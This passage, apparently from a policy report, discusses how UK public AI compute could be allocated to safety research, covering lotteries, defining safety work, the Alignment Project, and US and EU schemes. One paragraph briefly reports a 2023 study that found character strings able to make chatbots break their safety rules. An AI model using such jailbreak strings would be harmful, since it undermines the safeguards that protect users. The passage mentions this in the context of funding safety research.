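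A lottery among the middle-tier proposals makes sense because the panel has already rejected the weak ones, and small differences in score between the rest may depend mainly on who happened to review them. If the panel has a strong reason to prefer one middle-tier proposal, it should move that proposal to the top tier.

UKRI could recover hours from stalled projects more easily if it released them in stages, starting with a quarter of each winner's award. If the project with 1.2 million hours had used only 50,000 after three months, UKRI might cut its award by 500,000 and fund two small projects that lost the lottery. The cloud pilot already has a reserve list for a similar purpose, although BIST offers those places only if it opens another round.

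### Deciding what counts as safety research

A call for safety research proposals needs a definition of safety research, and so do the parties to Nvidia's donation. Safety research is hard to define because the same result can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment method that also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so a strict rule against improving capabilities would have excluded it.

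Without allocation rules, ordinary AI development could take most of the computing hours. A company might describe work to reduce factual errors as safety research, though it would have paid for that work anyway to improve its product. Safety scores can also mislead reviewers. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, compared safety test results with measures of models' general ability and found that many safety scores rise simply because models become more capable.

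Applicants could address part of this problem by measuring both safety and general ability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 70%. If a more capable model scores 70% without the method, the improvement may come from general ability. The case for calling the method a safety method is much stronger if the score rises while general ability stays the same.

Reviewers could also ask whether a company would do the work without public help. This criterion would favour neglected research, such as tests that might embarrass a developer. The main objection is that companies are most likely to adopt safety methods that also improve their products, so a method with no commercial value might work well and still go unused. It therefore seems better to score proposals on how much safety they add beyond ordinary development than to exclude everything that raises capabilities.

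Some projects need conditions on what happens to the results. A team that finds a better way to get an agent to complete hacking tasks helps both testers measuring the danger and attackers. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends exploring conditions on access to public compute, mainly to stop private companies from capturing the value. A call for safety projects could also set conditions for security, such as requiring teams to publish their methods but withhold the weights of any model they have trained to misbehave.

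### The Alignment Project

AISI already runs its own competition for outside safety researchers, the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project combines grants, computing access and mentoring from AISI's scientists, so winners get money and advice that AIRR awards don't include. An advisory board of outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, leads the project.

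Amazon Web Services was to supply the compute when the government launched the project in July 2025, with up to £5 million of cloud credits. At the assumed rental price of $2.50, that would buy

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000 \times 1.33}{2.50} \approx 2.7 \text{ million GPU-hours},$$

or about 44,000 for each of 60 projects. The total may have changed as the project grew, and theorists will need much less than people who train models. Still, 44,000 hours is in the gap between Gateway and the larger AIRR routes, so the Alignment Project may help the very teams that UKRI's system serves worst.

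AISI's main programme for outside researchers also relies on a company for computing power, even though AISI has priority on public machines. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back the programme. This is not a strong objection to the whole programme, because much alignment theory has little to do with any one company's product. But a researcher who wants to show that a backer's method does not work should have another source of chips, which a reserved pool on Isambard-AI would provide.

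### Schemes in the United States and Europe

The United States gave safety higher priority in its first national scheme. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, offering time on federal supercomputers and resources donated by companies. The pilot's first call focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interpretability, testing and resistance to attack. The foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects that May. Later calls covered a much wider range of subjects, so safety had priority only in the first call and had no permanent share of the machines. The foundation does not appear to have published a separate assessment of what the safety projects achieved.

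The European Union's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with training and technical advice. The EU had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. They mainly help start-ups and other businesses, which can apply for a small trial, for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, or for a larger amount that requires a fuller review. Scientists can apply through separate calls. None of the factories appears to reserve a share of its computing time for safety research, so a European safety team is in much the same position as a British one.

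The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, provides a clearer example of a reserved supply. In 2023 it opened a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips to outside safety researchers. Each chip has about a third of the 16-bit speed of a chip in Isambard-AI, and the whole cluster provides roughly 1.5% as much computing as Isambard-AI. Researchers used it for many of the experiments in a well-known 2023 study, which found strings of characters that could make several companies' chatbots break their safety rules. This suggests that a pool much smaller than 5 million GPU-hours can support influential work, although one result does not show that the average project was a good use of the chips.

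### What users said about the AIRR

The best evidence on whether the AIRR's open routes work comes from an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which BIST published in November 2026. It covers the government's setup of Isambard-AI and Dawn and the machines' first period of use. Salmon reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits were worth the time and effort of getting access, and around two-fifths said access had led to innovations, products or services.

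The people who gave these encouraging answers had received free computing time and may want more of it. "New innovations, products or services" could mean anything from a small software tool to a medical breakthrough. The survey cannot show what the same people would have achieved with rented chips or a smaller machine, and it does not show how much of the work concerned AI safety. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute, but that estimate also depends on what would have happened without the spending.

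UKRI's lotteries offer a much better test. Proposals in the middle tier are of similar quality, and chance alone decides which ones win. After two years, BIST could compare the papers, products and subsequent funding of winners and losers. A single round would have too few projects to reveal anything but a very large effect, so BIST would need to combine many rounds. The comparison would cost little, since UKRI already draws the lots and has the applicants' names.

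London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied. It also saw signs that capacity was starting to limit demand, particularly as start-ups began to receive time through Sovereign AI. Competition for hours has become harder, so the finding offers limited reassurance to safety researchers applying now.

### How much computing Britain needs

The Technopolis survey was part of a wider study of future demand, carried out under a four-month contract worth £162,290 (Contracts Finder, 2025). According to Salmon, Technopolis expects demand, measured in H100 GPU-hours, to rise from between 33 and 40 billion a year now to 1.1 trillion a year by 2031. That is a 28- to 33-fold rise, compared with the twentyfold expansion planned for the AIRR.

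How the study recruited respondents makes these totals less reliable. The University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure* addressed researchers as "active users of HPC for AI" (HPC is high-performance computing). The trade association techUK's *High-performance computing for AI* also invited people who expected to use it. Heavy users had the most reason to reply to either invitation. If Technopolis applied respondents' average use to a wider population, its total would be too high. The survey could also have missed people who gave up on large machines, including safety researchers who turned to smaller experiments because they could not get enough chips.

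A rough check suggests that overestimation is the bigger problem. The current figure equals about 4 million H100s running all year, more than twice as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The 2031 figure equals about 126 million H100s, which at 700 watts each would need 88 gigawatts, roughly twice Britain's peak electricity demand. Newer chips will need less power for the same work, but the forecast still looks more like a total of what people want than a feasible plan.

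Technopolis also used publication records to see which fields are turning to AI. References to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, rising by more than 200% over five years. This shows how widely interest has spread, but some of this work, such as a historian's study of chatbots, may not require GPUs.

National totals are of little use for deciding how large a safety pool should be. UKRI could learn more by opening a pool and counting the hours requested in proposals that pass review. In the worked example, proposals in the top and middle tiers requested 6 million GPU-hours and received 5 million, so the measured shortage would be 1 million.
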